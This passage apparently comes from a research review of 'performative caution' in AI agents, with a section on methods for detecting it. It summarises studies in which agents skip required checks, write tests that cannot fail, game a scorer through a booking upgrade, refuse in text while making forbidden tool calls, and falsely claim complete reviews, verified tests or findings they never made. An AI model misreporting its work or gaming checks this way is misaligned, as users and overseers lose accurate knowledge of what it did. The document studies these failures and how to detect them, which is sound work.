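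There is some evidence for each. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that open models in a simulated airline's customer service broke the rules when they had not checked them, rather than after learning that an action was forbidden. That suggests a low $f$. The results with withheld records suggest the opposite. DeepSeek's average number of queries to the affected tool rose from 1.12 to 2.57 when the record was missing, and the other two agents also queried it more. In 65 of the 66 episodes in which an agent acted anyway, it had used that tool at some point. These episodes look like run C, but the count only shows that the agent used the tool. It may have asked for a different record, or acted before it saw that the decisive one was missing.

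The team narrowed that gap by giving the agent the relevant tool responses while the decisive record remained unavailable. Agents then acted in 13 to 18 of the 43 episodes, and only Qwen's drop was clearly larger than chance. This seems to be the study's best evidence that agents sometimes have the result of a check and proceed anyway.

All three agents acted much less often when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This was the most surprising result, because an agent looking for an excuse to proceed would have used that claim as one. Perhaps training has made models suspicious of people who vouch for things the system can't confirm, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

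Neither an explicit warning nor urgency had a clear effect. When irrelevant records were added to the tool responses, the agents made about one more lookup per episode, with no clear change in how often they acted. Someone who judged caution by counting lookups would have wrongly concluded that the agents had become more careful.

Changing what the agents could find changed what they did, so these checks were not just for show. But Lin and colleagues say their analysis does not reveal what a model relies on internally. A log records which information was available and what the agent did next, but many internal processes could connect the two. An agent might stop because it understood which fact was missing, or because tool responses with missing records generally make it less likely to continue. The changed conditions also had only one run per case, so the results cannot distinguish an agent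 that acts half the time in every case from one that always acts in half of the cases.

The interventions did not include Claude or GPT, but a separate test gives some idea of how they would have done. In each of its 99 scenarios, the agent looked up the evidence for a proposed action and gave a verdict. A third of the proposals were valid, a third contained a wrong detail, and a third lacked a decisive record. Claude in Claude Code made five errors and GPT in Codex made six, so Claude handled at least 28 of the 33 scenarios with a missing record correctly, and GPT at least 27. However, giving a verdict is easier than holding back in the middle of a task, because the question itself suggests that the answer could be no.

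### Skipped checks that end well

A skipped check usually goes unnoticed because it would usually have found no problem. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The benchmark's scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Suppose the policy allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a booking they say they made that morning. If the agent takes the customer's word and the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct and the scorer doesn't detect the skipped check.

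The team took code that a program had generated from the policy to check each change to a booking, and ran it on the changes agents had made. Whenever the code needed a piece of information, they searched the earlier part of the log for a lookup that would have supplied it. Six models did 200 runs each. In 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed something, the outcome was correct but a required lookup was missing. Most often, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without confirming the flight was available.

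GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of policy violations of the six models (12% of runs) but the highest rate of near misses. A low violation rate may therefore depend more on which customers the agent served than on whether it checked. The method probably undercounts empty checks, because it counts any earlier lookup as a check whether or not the agent used the result. It also doesn't record whether the agent had promised to check.

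Testing can miss an agent that sometimes skips a check. In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes tables on request, 2% of the tables are in use, and the agent skips the query that checks for use in 17% of deletions. It would delete a table in use about once in 290 requests, so a test of 200 requests would have about an even chance of finding no such deletion.

The benchmark's scorer can reward worse behavior than this. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, a workaround that made it eligible for cancellation, and then canceled both without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The agent got full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome.

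The customers' claims in *Near-Miss* seem to have had the opposite effect from the requester's assurance in the withheld-record experiment. One difference is that the requester vouched for a record the system couldn't produce, while the airline customer's story conflicted with nothing the agent had seen. Agents may question a claim that contradicts a tool result but accept one that makes a lookup seem unnecessary.

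### Knowing a risk and taking it

Tang and colleagues compared how often models recognize a danger with how often they avoid it. They tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025 on 328 simulated sessions in which an agent had done something risky. The models recognized the danger more than 98% of the time when given an abstract description of the risky action, and in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases when given the session itself. When the researchers put them into the session just before the risky step and told them to continue, the models acted completely safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

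The design makes this gap look larger than it is. Every item in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The third test started from sessions in which an agent had already gone wrong, and a model passed only if it got the highest possible safety score. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o from 9.1% to 53.6% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 15.6% to 69.2%, so these models had knowledge that they did not use without a reminder.

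Newer models still judge actions better than they carry them out, but much of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of doing the whole task, and less of it from disregarding known dangers. Lin and colleagues gave DeepSeek and GLM all the evidence and a valid proposed action in 100 of their single-action cases. The models recognized the action as valid 95% to 99% of the time, but succeeded 28% to 52% of the time when they had to do the same tasks themselves. In the test with 99 scenarios, where agents had to find the evidence but did not have to work out the action, most of the gaps were between 5 and 13 points, and one pair did better when it had to look things up.

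### Refusing in words and making the call

An agent can also refuse a request in writing and still make the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models harmful requests in regulated fields such as medicine and finance. They counted the runs in which the agent refused in its final message but had made a forbidden call. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of runs and the other five models in 2% to 8%. With another prompt, which included an instruction to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool, 219 such runs remained, about 5% of the total.

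Some of these agents may have behaved sensibly, although this looks like a clear case of performative caution. The scoring used the agent's message after its last tool call, and in four of the six fields it counted any call to a tool that read sensitive data as forbidden. An agent could have looked at the data, realized what it was and declined to pass it on. Other runs are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real social security number into a tool call.

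Other researchers have found the same mismatch between what agents say and what they do. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), seven open models refused requests in their text after making the tool call, at an overall rate of 33.6%. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, observed agents writing refusals that followed policy while proposing unsafe calls. Blocking the calls did not always stop the agents from proposing them.

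In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared separate runs of the same harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that five open models refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so this change in wording may explain part of the difference.

The researchers also looked in the models' activations for a direction associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all.

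In all these experiments the request itself was harmful, whereas a request to delete an old table is harmless in itself and the danger comes from the database. The experiments show that an agent's refusal is not reliable evidence of what it has done, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would use a list of dependencies.

### Confirmations and warnings

There is less evidence on requests for confirmation. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into rules for tool calls, replays recorded customer-service runs under a rule that each confirmation covers only one change. Most of the calls its rules would have refused were second changes made on a single confirmation. In those cases, the agent had asked for and received a genuine confirmation, then used it for another change as well. Some customers may have agreed to both changes at once, so the count doesn't show how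 many changes went ahead without consent.

It is more important to know whether agents ask more often when the risk is higher. Replaying finished runs can't show this, because the same request doesn't appear in both a safe and an unsafe state.

Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort 254 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made a forbidden call. In 222 of them, the model's reasoning had identified the risk before making the call. In one run, the model recognized that the prompt wanted it to play an "evil confidant" and decided not to. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to see them.

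However, all 254 runs were failures, and Claude made fewer forbidden calls than any other model in the study. Its warnings would still be a sign of safer behavior if it identified the risk even more often in the runs where it made no forbidden calls, but the analysis doesn't include those runs.

### Tests that cannot fail

An agent can run a check and read the result, but choose a check that would have passed anyway. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for the Zstandard compression format. He ran 26 versions of the prompt 160 times each and used hidden tests to measure whether the programs worked. Most versions named a technique or tool for testing software or proving it correct. No technique did much better than giving no testing instructions, which scored above average.

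The agents mostly copied the outward form of each technique. Zstandard requires some data to be read in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often failed to account for this. Many also tested their code on data that was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed whether or not the code read it in the right order. If the action is "the test passes" and the state is whether the code has this bug, the state sensitivity is 0.

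In differential testing, a programmer compares independent implementations to see where they disagree. None of the 160 agents told to do this built two full implementations. Of the 135 that did something similar on a smaller scale, most wrote nearly the same code twice, with the same bug in both. Agents using Verus, a tool for proving that code meets its specification, often proved only what they had already assumed. Agents told to use fuzzing, or testing with random inputs, mostly sent random bytes that the program rejected at once. Ten generated realistically structured inputs, and five of the ten agents found real bugs.

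When the prompt asked agents to audit their finished code, 151 of the 160 reported finding a problem and changed something. These were working checks, since their results affected what the agents did next. But the agents asked to audit did about as well overall as those given no instructions, and they often repeated in the audit the mistakes they had made in the code.

When asked, the agents could identify where bugs were likely, including the reversed data, so ignorance of the risks doesn't fully explain this. Luu suspects their training is the cause. He passes on a suggestion that agents test badly because most of the testing they learned from is bad, which is a version of the copying view. He also points to research that trains models to write ordinary unit tests, which would be closer to the reward view. His experiment didn't test either explanation. It used one model and mainly one task,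 and he warns against reading much into the ranking of the techniques.

### Copying, reward and substance

These results contradict the extreme version of the copying view, because an agent that had learned only to look and then act would not have acted 55 to 70 points less often when a record changed. A weaker version fits better. If demonstrations rarely contain a failed lookup, they teach agents little about what to do after one, which is consistent with agents acting in about half of the episodes with a missing record. Luu's agents, which reproduced familiar kinds of tests under new names, also appear to be imitating.

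The reward view is better at explaining skipped lookups. A grader like τ²-bench's gives full credit when an agent skips a check and gets lucky, so training with such a grader would teach agents to skip checks that seldom change the outcome. But *Near-Miss* contains no evidence about how developers trained its six models. Luu's results are also hard to explain with this view. He told the agents nothing about the hidden tests, but better checks would have helped them pass, so a model trained to pass tests should have had some reason to check better.

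The best evidence that agents act on what their checks find is that they often stop when a record contradicts the action, and that open agents in the airline tasks rarely broke a rule after learning it. The evidence against this comes from agents that received the relevant tool responses but acted without the decisive record, and from tests that could not fail. When given the name of a technique, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced its form but usually little else.

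None of these studies isolates demonstrations as the cause, because they all tested finished models, whose training combined general text, demonstrations and reinforcement learning in proportions that outsiders don't know. Training also can't explain all of the variation, because GLM-5.2 behaved differently in two harnesses even though its weights were the same. In the single-action cases, it acted too early 66% of the time in its own family's harness and 29% of the time in the shared one. It never acted in 1% of cases in the first and 37% in the second, and its success rate was just under a third in both.

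## Whether agents' accounts of their checks match the record

The three views also lead to different predictions about what agents write when they finish. If agents copy the signs of care, they will end a review with the sentence that usually ends a careful one, whatever they did beforehand. If training rewarded the look of care, false claims should be most common for checks that take a long time to do but only a few words to report. If adopting the form of careful work usually leads agents to do the work, an agent that has to state what it read should read more, or at least admit what it skipped.

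*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 study of agent sessions in everyday use, compares each agent's plan and report with the log of its tool calls. An overclaim is a report of work that the log shows the agent did not do. A single run can reveal an overclaim, but measuring state sensitivity takes many runs in two states.

### Five review tasks

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, from five review tasks:

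- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the configuration of a cloud system (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- turning a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 documents)

The tasks in this study were long but feasible, whereas some earlier studies had made tasks impossible, for example by breaking tools or removing files. The material for each task fitted into the context window of every proprietary model tested, filling at most 76% of the smallest window. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to explain how they had scoped the review.

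Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

To decide whether an agent had opened a file, the researchers searched the tool results in the log for lines that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if they found one such line, even if a subagent (another agent given part of the work by the first) had read it. A filename in a directory listing did not count. Under this generous standard, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

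A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed a complete review. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, a single judgment matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
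|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. That isn't necessarily a fault, since most of the tasks asked for a one-page brief and a good reviewer may sample or search the files. The problem is that in 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't report that it had left files unopened, even though the prompt had asked about scope.

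Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 misled users only by falsely claiming a complete review, which it did in 36 runs, and it admitted that its review was incomplete in the other 25. Grok-4.6 usually misled users by not mentioning that its review was incomplete (54 runs), and made only 8 false claims.

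An agent's claim of a complete review is weak evidence that the review was complete. On the most favorable assumption, that all 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review, the claim would be true in 366 of 775 cases, or 47%. A reader who ignored the agent's report would have put the chance at 32%.

### The audit that opened 41 files

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the billing service's 100 files and saw 42% of the lines. It told the user, "I read the full service source", and listed the parts it said it had covered, from the login and encryption code to the connections with outside payment and messaging services.

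The 59 unopened files included three of the four files with planted defects. The service stored full card numbers and returned them to callers, issued statement download links that never expired, kept password-reset links in a log, and stored partners' bank details unencrypted. Fable reported none of these.

In its message, the agent correctly said the program had roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files. But a command can count files and lines without displaying any code, so accurate totals don't show that an agent read any of it. The whole program would have taken up 3.5% of the smallest context window in the study, so lack of space didn't prevent the agent from reading it. In another run, GPT-5.6-luna read every line without using subagents and found all four defects.

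Smyth and colleagues chose their examples partly for low coverage, so these runs are not typical. In the most extreme one, Claude Sonnet 5 was reviewing 240 proofs, opened only one, and wrote that it had read all of them in full.

Some reports misled without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. That was true, but compiling a module doesn't show the agent its text, and the agent never displayed 85 of them. Its review missed a planted defect in one of those 85.

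### What the claims concealed

In runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, agents missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as in runs where they touched every file. The false claim can't have caused the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Together with the totals in the table, these rates imply that about 80% of the misses happened because the agent had not seen all the evidence.

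The comparison also pools tasks of different difficulty. Agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot, which helps explain why the honest but incomplete runs have the worst miss rate in the table. Users in those runs at least knew that the review was partial. Of the 1,702 missed defects, 993 (58%) were in runs whose reports gave no such warning.

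An agent can also open the right file and still give a false account of checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the flawed proofs by itself and asked for the usual approval. When the model approved the proof, it had restated the flawed step in a corrected form without noting the change. It then wrote that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line, although the flawed step was the only one with no justification. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument instead of verifying the one on the page. OverclaimBench would not count such a report as an overclaim, because the agent did open the file.

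### Handing the reading to subagents

If agents leave files unopened because the reading is tedious, dividing it among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 further runs. Half the prompts required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and half forbade it.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left files unopened | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
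| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is right for the reviews that stayed incomplete. But a user who doesn't know in advance which reviews are incomplete would care more about the third row, where the rate of misleading reports fell by a third.

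The rise in the second row may not mean that delegation makes agents less honest, because the two conditions have different sets of incomplete runs. With subagents, files may go unread because a subagent skipped them and told the main agent it had read them. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The main agent's report is still false in that case, but it skipped a different check, which was to compare its subagents' claims with what they did.

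### How far the rates generalize

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agent work in general. They used only five tasks and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the collections large and spread the evidence across connected files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims.

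Context limits may also have affected the open models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the defects when run through one hosting company and 42% through another, so the hosting service can matter too. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work, which would make the measured rates too low.

### Tests that agents reported but never ran

Reports from ordinary work contain the same kinds of false claim, though apparently less often. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5. Claude flagged and grouped clear mistakes, and Anthropic published examples.

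In 16 of the 886 uses, or 1.8%, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it edited a workflow that produces revenue reports. It checked the structure and types of the code but didn't run the workflow, and it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow straight away and it failed.

A larger group, 41 uses or 4.6%, were guesses stated as fact. In one case, a user had just switched on a change to a live system and asked the model to watch for trouble. Six minutes in, the model described the release as healthy, and an hour later it still saw no reason to reverse the change. It had been searching the logs for one kind of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Once the problem was known, the model estimated that the incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the real figure was around a million.

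In the first case, the model described a test that never happened. In the second, it did check the system, and the result could have changed its advice, but it searched for only one error and then claimed more than that search had shown. More honesty about its own actions would have prevented the first report. The second also needed a broader search, or at least a sentence naming the error the model had searched for.

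In three uses, the model invented details. While looking for bugs in a credential storage system, the model opened a test session to check whether two credentials with the same name would collide. It did nothing in the session, then wrote up the collision as a finding. When the user questioned this, the model found that the session contained no activity and admitted that "we never looked".

Real checks can also go out of date. In a session that Anthropic chose as typical, the model described a code change as "verified by tonight's run", although it had edited the code after that run. The user had to push the model to test the final version. Anthropic still rated the session as largely successful.

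These counts include only what a Claude model flagged as a clear mistake, so they may be too low. They also can't be compared directly with the OverclaimBench rates, because most everyday requests don't involve reading hundreds of files.

### Short tests of diligence

In controlled tests of diligence described in the same system card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 small programs for analyzing data, with a flaw planted in either the data or the code. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both noticed the flaw every time, but Mythos 5 described it less plainly. In one case, a script counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 fixed the calculation and told the user how to undo the fix. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a "convention", and mentioned that they lowered the averages.

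In another test, Anthropic chose coding sessions that contained clear problems, such as failing tests, and in which an earlier model had gone on to mislead the user. It then asked a new model to summarize the work. Some requests included praise for a good job. Older Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the rest. The new model had not done the work, so the test measures whether it reports failures it can see, not whether it remembers what it skipped.

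Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 questions about code. The questions looked easy but required tracing calls through several files, and the model got one wrong. When it had no tools and the user asked for the exact command for an unfamiliar program, it always said it didn't know.

Mythos 5 was less careful when a user quoted a subtly wrong command from a colleague and the model had tools for checking it. It was more likely to run the command as given and correct itself afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first and then run a correct command. Running the command first does little harm if it only reads data, but if it deletes data, the mistake may be impossible to correct.

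These results look hard to reconcile with OverclaimBench, where the same model, under the name Fable 5, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The most likely explanation is task length, since a model can get nearly everything right when a question requires five files and still stop partway through a hundred. Anthropic describes its diligence tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations and expects failures of this kind mostly in longer sessions.

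Anthropic describes one session in which that seems to have happened. It had asked the model to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but the model made one tool call and declared that no relevant papers existed. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. These descriptions don't settle the cause, but the log shows that the search was not exhaustive.

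The system card also tests whether models disclose their own misconduct. In tasks where answers had leaked into files that the model should not have used, Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about 25% of episodes, even when explicitly asked to. Claude models in general mentioned leaked information less often when the prompt called its use "cheating". Yet in the vast majority of cases they confessed when asked directly afterwards, so in these cases, at least, they could have given an accurate report earlier.

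### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent may also leave out why a check or task could not go ahead. OpenAI was testing for related behavior by September 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* included sections on deception in coding work and on a broken search tool.

OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

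OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests the models could often recognize the obstacle but did not mention it by default. Such an omission could be harmful in the deletion example. If the list of dependencies is missing and the agent writes only that it removed the table, the user has no reason to suspect that nobody could check what was using it.

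### Complaints from developers

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use. It covers 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

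Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the complaints, or about 3,640 episodes. That is about one episode for every six sessions, though some sessions contained more than one. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked, or that tests or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of these episodes, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set, despite visible evidence that it had not.

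The method probably misses the most successful false reports, because a developer who believes an agent's claim and moves on leaves no complaint to find. It also counts some honest mistakes as false reports, such as when an agent runs a reasonable test and then wrongly announces success. In 48% of the self-reporting episodes, the researchers' model could not determine the cause from the conversation.

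Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes. The overall rate of complaints per message fell, however, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more common. When the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. Inaccurate reports made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%) than in code editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions made up more of the later data, so the change in mix may account for part of the trend.

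Agents rarely correct themselves without prompting. Across all kinds of complaint, 1,504 episodes had a recorded resolution. The agent corrected itself without prompting in 3% of these episodes, and only after the developer objected in 91%.

### What a false report proves

A false report shows that an agent claimed a check it didn't do, but not how careful the rest of its work was. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and found three of the four planted defects. It then wrote that it had read all 221 and that this was "not a sample". In another run, it read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and found two of the three flawed ones. It told the user how many it had read and named the unread proofs as the main gap. The review with the false report covered far more of its material than the one with the honest report.

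An agent that deletes tables can also act on its checks but report them falsely, or the reverse. Suppose an agent always queries the dependencies, stops when the billing report uses the table, and claims in every report that it has also read all the scripts in the project, which it never does. Its state sensitivity could be 0.95 even though every report was false. The agent in run C could truthfully report that its query had found the billing report and that it had deleted the table anyway, but its check was worthless because it ignored the result.

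One model can behave better than another but report its work less fully. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, though they left obstacles out of their reports more often in the two tests mentioned above.

File reviews are also limited as evidence about performative caution because the agent only reads and then writes, without taking any consequential action. Smyth and colleagues can show that an agent's claim to have read everything did not depend on whether it had, but they can't show whether the same agent would delete a table without looking. The experiments with withheld and contradictory records are better evidence on that question.

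Of the three views, the results count most clearly against the hopeful one, at least for reports. The agents knew that they had to explain the scope of their review, but only 19.6% of those with a gap admitted it. Agents claimed to have covered everything about as often when under 10% of the material had reached them as when almost all of it had. A stock closing sentence learned from demonstrations would produce that pattern, and so would a grader that rewards confident reports. False claims were harder to elicit with simpler collections, which fits the reward view slightly better because an agent gains little by faking a check that takes a few seconds. But Smyth and colleagues did not vary the models' training, so their results can't show which cause matters more.

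## How to detect copied caution in a trained agent

Testers of a finished agent usually can't see how its developers trained it, but they can read its logs, run it on databases that differ in one record, edit the text it continues from and, with access to the weights, look inside the model. These options give six methods. The easiest needs only a log and can show that a check never ran, but showing that a check made a difference requires an intervention.

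### Matching each claim to a tool call

The tester lists every check that the agent announced or reported, finds the tool call that would have carried it out, and reads the result. The call must concern the table being deleted, not one with a similar name, and must come before the deletion. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) takes the same approach to code by re-testing ten claims by agents that they had fixed something.

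Matching by hand is slow in a session with hundreds of calls. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that automates much of the work. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session transcript, including the tool calls and their output. A language model then groups the records into steps and adds labeled links between them. A "checked_by" link connects a change to the test that checked it, and a "supports" link connects evidence to the claim it backs. A reviewer can start from the sentence "nothing uses this table" and follow the links back to the query behind it, or find that there is no query.

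The links can also show how much a check covered. In one of the two case studies, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, and its tests passed. The agent looked at how the library handles missing nodes only after that, then patched the function and ran a second set of tests. Its final status mentioned only one passing run. The graph recorded the two runs separately, so a reviewer could see which behavior each one tested.

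Kim and colleagues warn that the links are a model's interpretation and may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A missing link can mean that the agent skipped a check, or that the agent did the check and the program overlooked it, so the reviewer still has to open the copied records. They don't measure how often the links are right.

Matching catches run B, where the query is missing. It misses run C, where the agent queries the database and ignores the answer, and it also counts checks that were never likely to find anything. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' checks miss errors. They ran ten agents on command-line tasks, rebuilt each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment, and ran the official tests on it to find out whether it was right when the agent checked it. The agents checked their work 99.53%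 of the time, so an audit that counted checks would have given them nearly full marks, but they noticed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no problem, the solution was right 51.52% of the time.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) includes a scoring guide for the quality of checking. On its scale of verification failure, independent checks that change behavior score 0, "ceremonial" checking scores 4, and no checking scores 5. The ranking is sensible, but a reviewer often can't tell from a single log what the agent would have done if the check had given a different result.

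### When the conversation passes and the database doesn't

Matching also fails if whoever does it accepts talk about a check as evidence that the check was done. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that coding agents write to judge other agents' work, gives an example. In a banking task from τ²-bench, a simulated customer, Yuki Nakamura, asks whether she has spent enough to qualify for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent should verify her identity, check her transactions, tell her that she qualifies and leave her application for another card in the database.

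The researchers removed from a correct run the call in which the agent logged the identity verification, along with the result of that call. They kept the rest of the conversation, including the date of birth and address that the customer gave when asked. The benchmark's scorer rejects this version because the database has no record of the verification.

A judging program written by OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, accepted the run. The program looked for a verification record, but it also accepted a conversation in which the agent being judged used a word such as "verify" and the customer supplied one of her details. The *Veritas* system gives the same coding agent an extra rule that the program must judge by the database if the database can show whether the agent met a requirement. The rule exists because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything. The program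 written under that rule required the record and rejected the run.

This is a single case, and the researchers made it by deleting messages, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't show how common it is. The verification record in the database isn't conclusive either, because the agent creates it by calling a tool and could presumably do so without comparing the date of birth with the one on file. A log of lookups that the bank's system writes automatically would be better evidence.

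When the careful choice is to do nothing, comparing databases also can't distinguish an agent that investigated and declined to act from one that never started. *Veritas* audited 146 τ²-bench tasks and found 24 in which an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison.

The right way to check an agent's report is to compare it with the real state. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces, tested this in 144 matched pairs of runs, where one run in each pair included a check of the final state and the other did not. The check reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 38). It made no difference for a GPT model that already reported its results conservatively.

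### Which claims a program can settle

A query can settle the claim "No report reads this table", but it may not settle "This table is safe to delete", since someone might open the table by hand once a year. Anyone who wants to match claims automatically has to separate these two kinds, and the obvious shortcut is to ask a model to do it.

Rhodes (2026) tested that shortcut in *Not Self-Decidable*. Four models from three companies labeled 832 conditions from rules and instructions as either mechanical, meaning a fixed procedure could check them, or needing judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases. They often disagreed on conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, a US financial regulator, with some models calling too many conditions mechanical and others too few. On the rules of a credit agent already in use, all four erred toward calling conditions mechanical,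 mislabeling 29% to 71% of those that needed judgment, depending on the model.

Rhodes attributes this to how such rules read. A rule about a field called "customer_consent_logged" would only confirm what the agent reported, because the agent fills in that field, even though the rule looks like a simple lookup for a program.

Asking several models doesn't help much when they all make the same mistake. Of the credit agent's conditions that all four models called mechanical, 83% really were, compared with 67% of the whole set. Rhodes therefore tests the check itself. The check must read fields the agent can't write, give a different answer when someone changes those fields, and give the same answer when someone only rewords the record. This procedure rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly accepted, but it approved only about half as many conditions overall.

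The sample is small, since only 24 of the credit agent's 73 conditions needed judgment, and the original models, such as GPT-4o, were fairly old. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse on the same rules, misclassifying 92% of the judgment conditions as mechanical.

### Comparing markers in risky and harmless tasks

A tester can also give the agent tasks that differ in risk and count the signs of caution in each. If the agent warns the user before 90% of deletions and 88% of read-only queries, its warnings carry almost no information about risk. This test catches agents that warn about everything or ask for confirmation before every step.

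Which cases to compare depends on whether the marker comes before or after the query. An agent writes "let me check" before it knows what the query will find, so even a careful agent should write it equally often whether or not the billing report uses the table. It should write the phrase more often before deleting something than before listing a folder. A warning that follows the query should depend on what the query found.

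An agent may also have learned to warn about tasks that contain alarming words rather than tasks that are dangerous. The tester can check for this by including harmless tasks that sound dangerous, such as deleting an empty scratch table called "production_test", and dangerous tasks that sound routine, such as "tidy up the tables we don't need".

Even when an agent's markers of caution track risk well, the agent may not act on that risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the risk in most of the runs in which it went on to make a forbidden call. Counting markers can therefore reveal empty ones, but it can't show that an agent is careful.

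### Changing the state

To estimate state sensitivity, the tester uses many pairs of databases that differ only in whether the billing report reads the table. The tester runs the agent on each database in a fresh session and records whether the agent deletes the table.

Ordinary logs are a poor substitute for tests that set a table's state by hand. Unused tables often have names like "old_orders", so in the logs, an agent that deletes anything called "old" would appear to respond to whether tables are in use. A test can remove this correlation by changing whether a table is in use while keeping its name the same.

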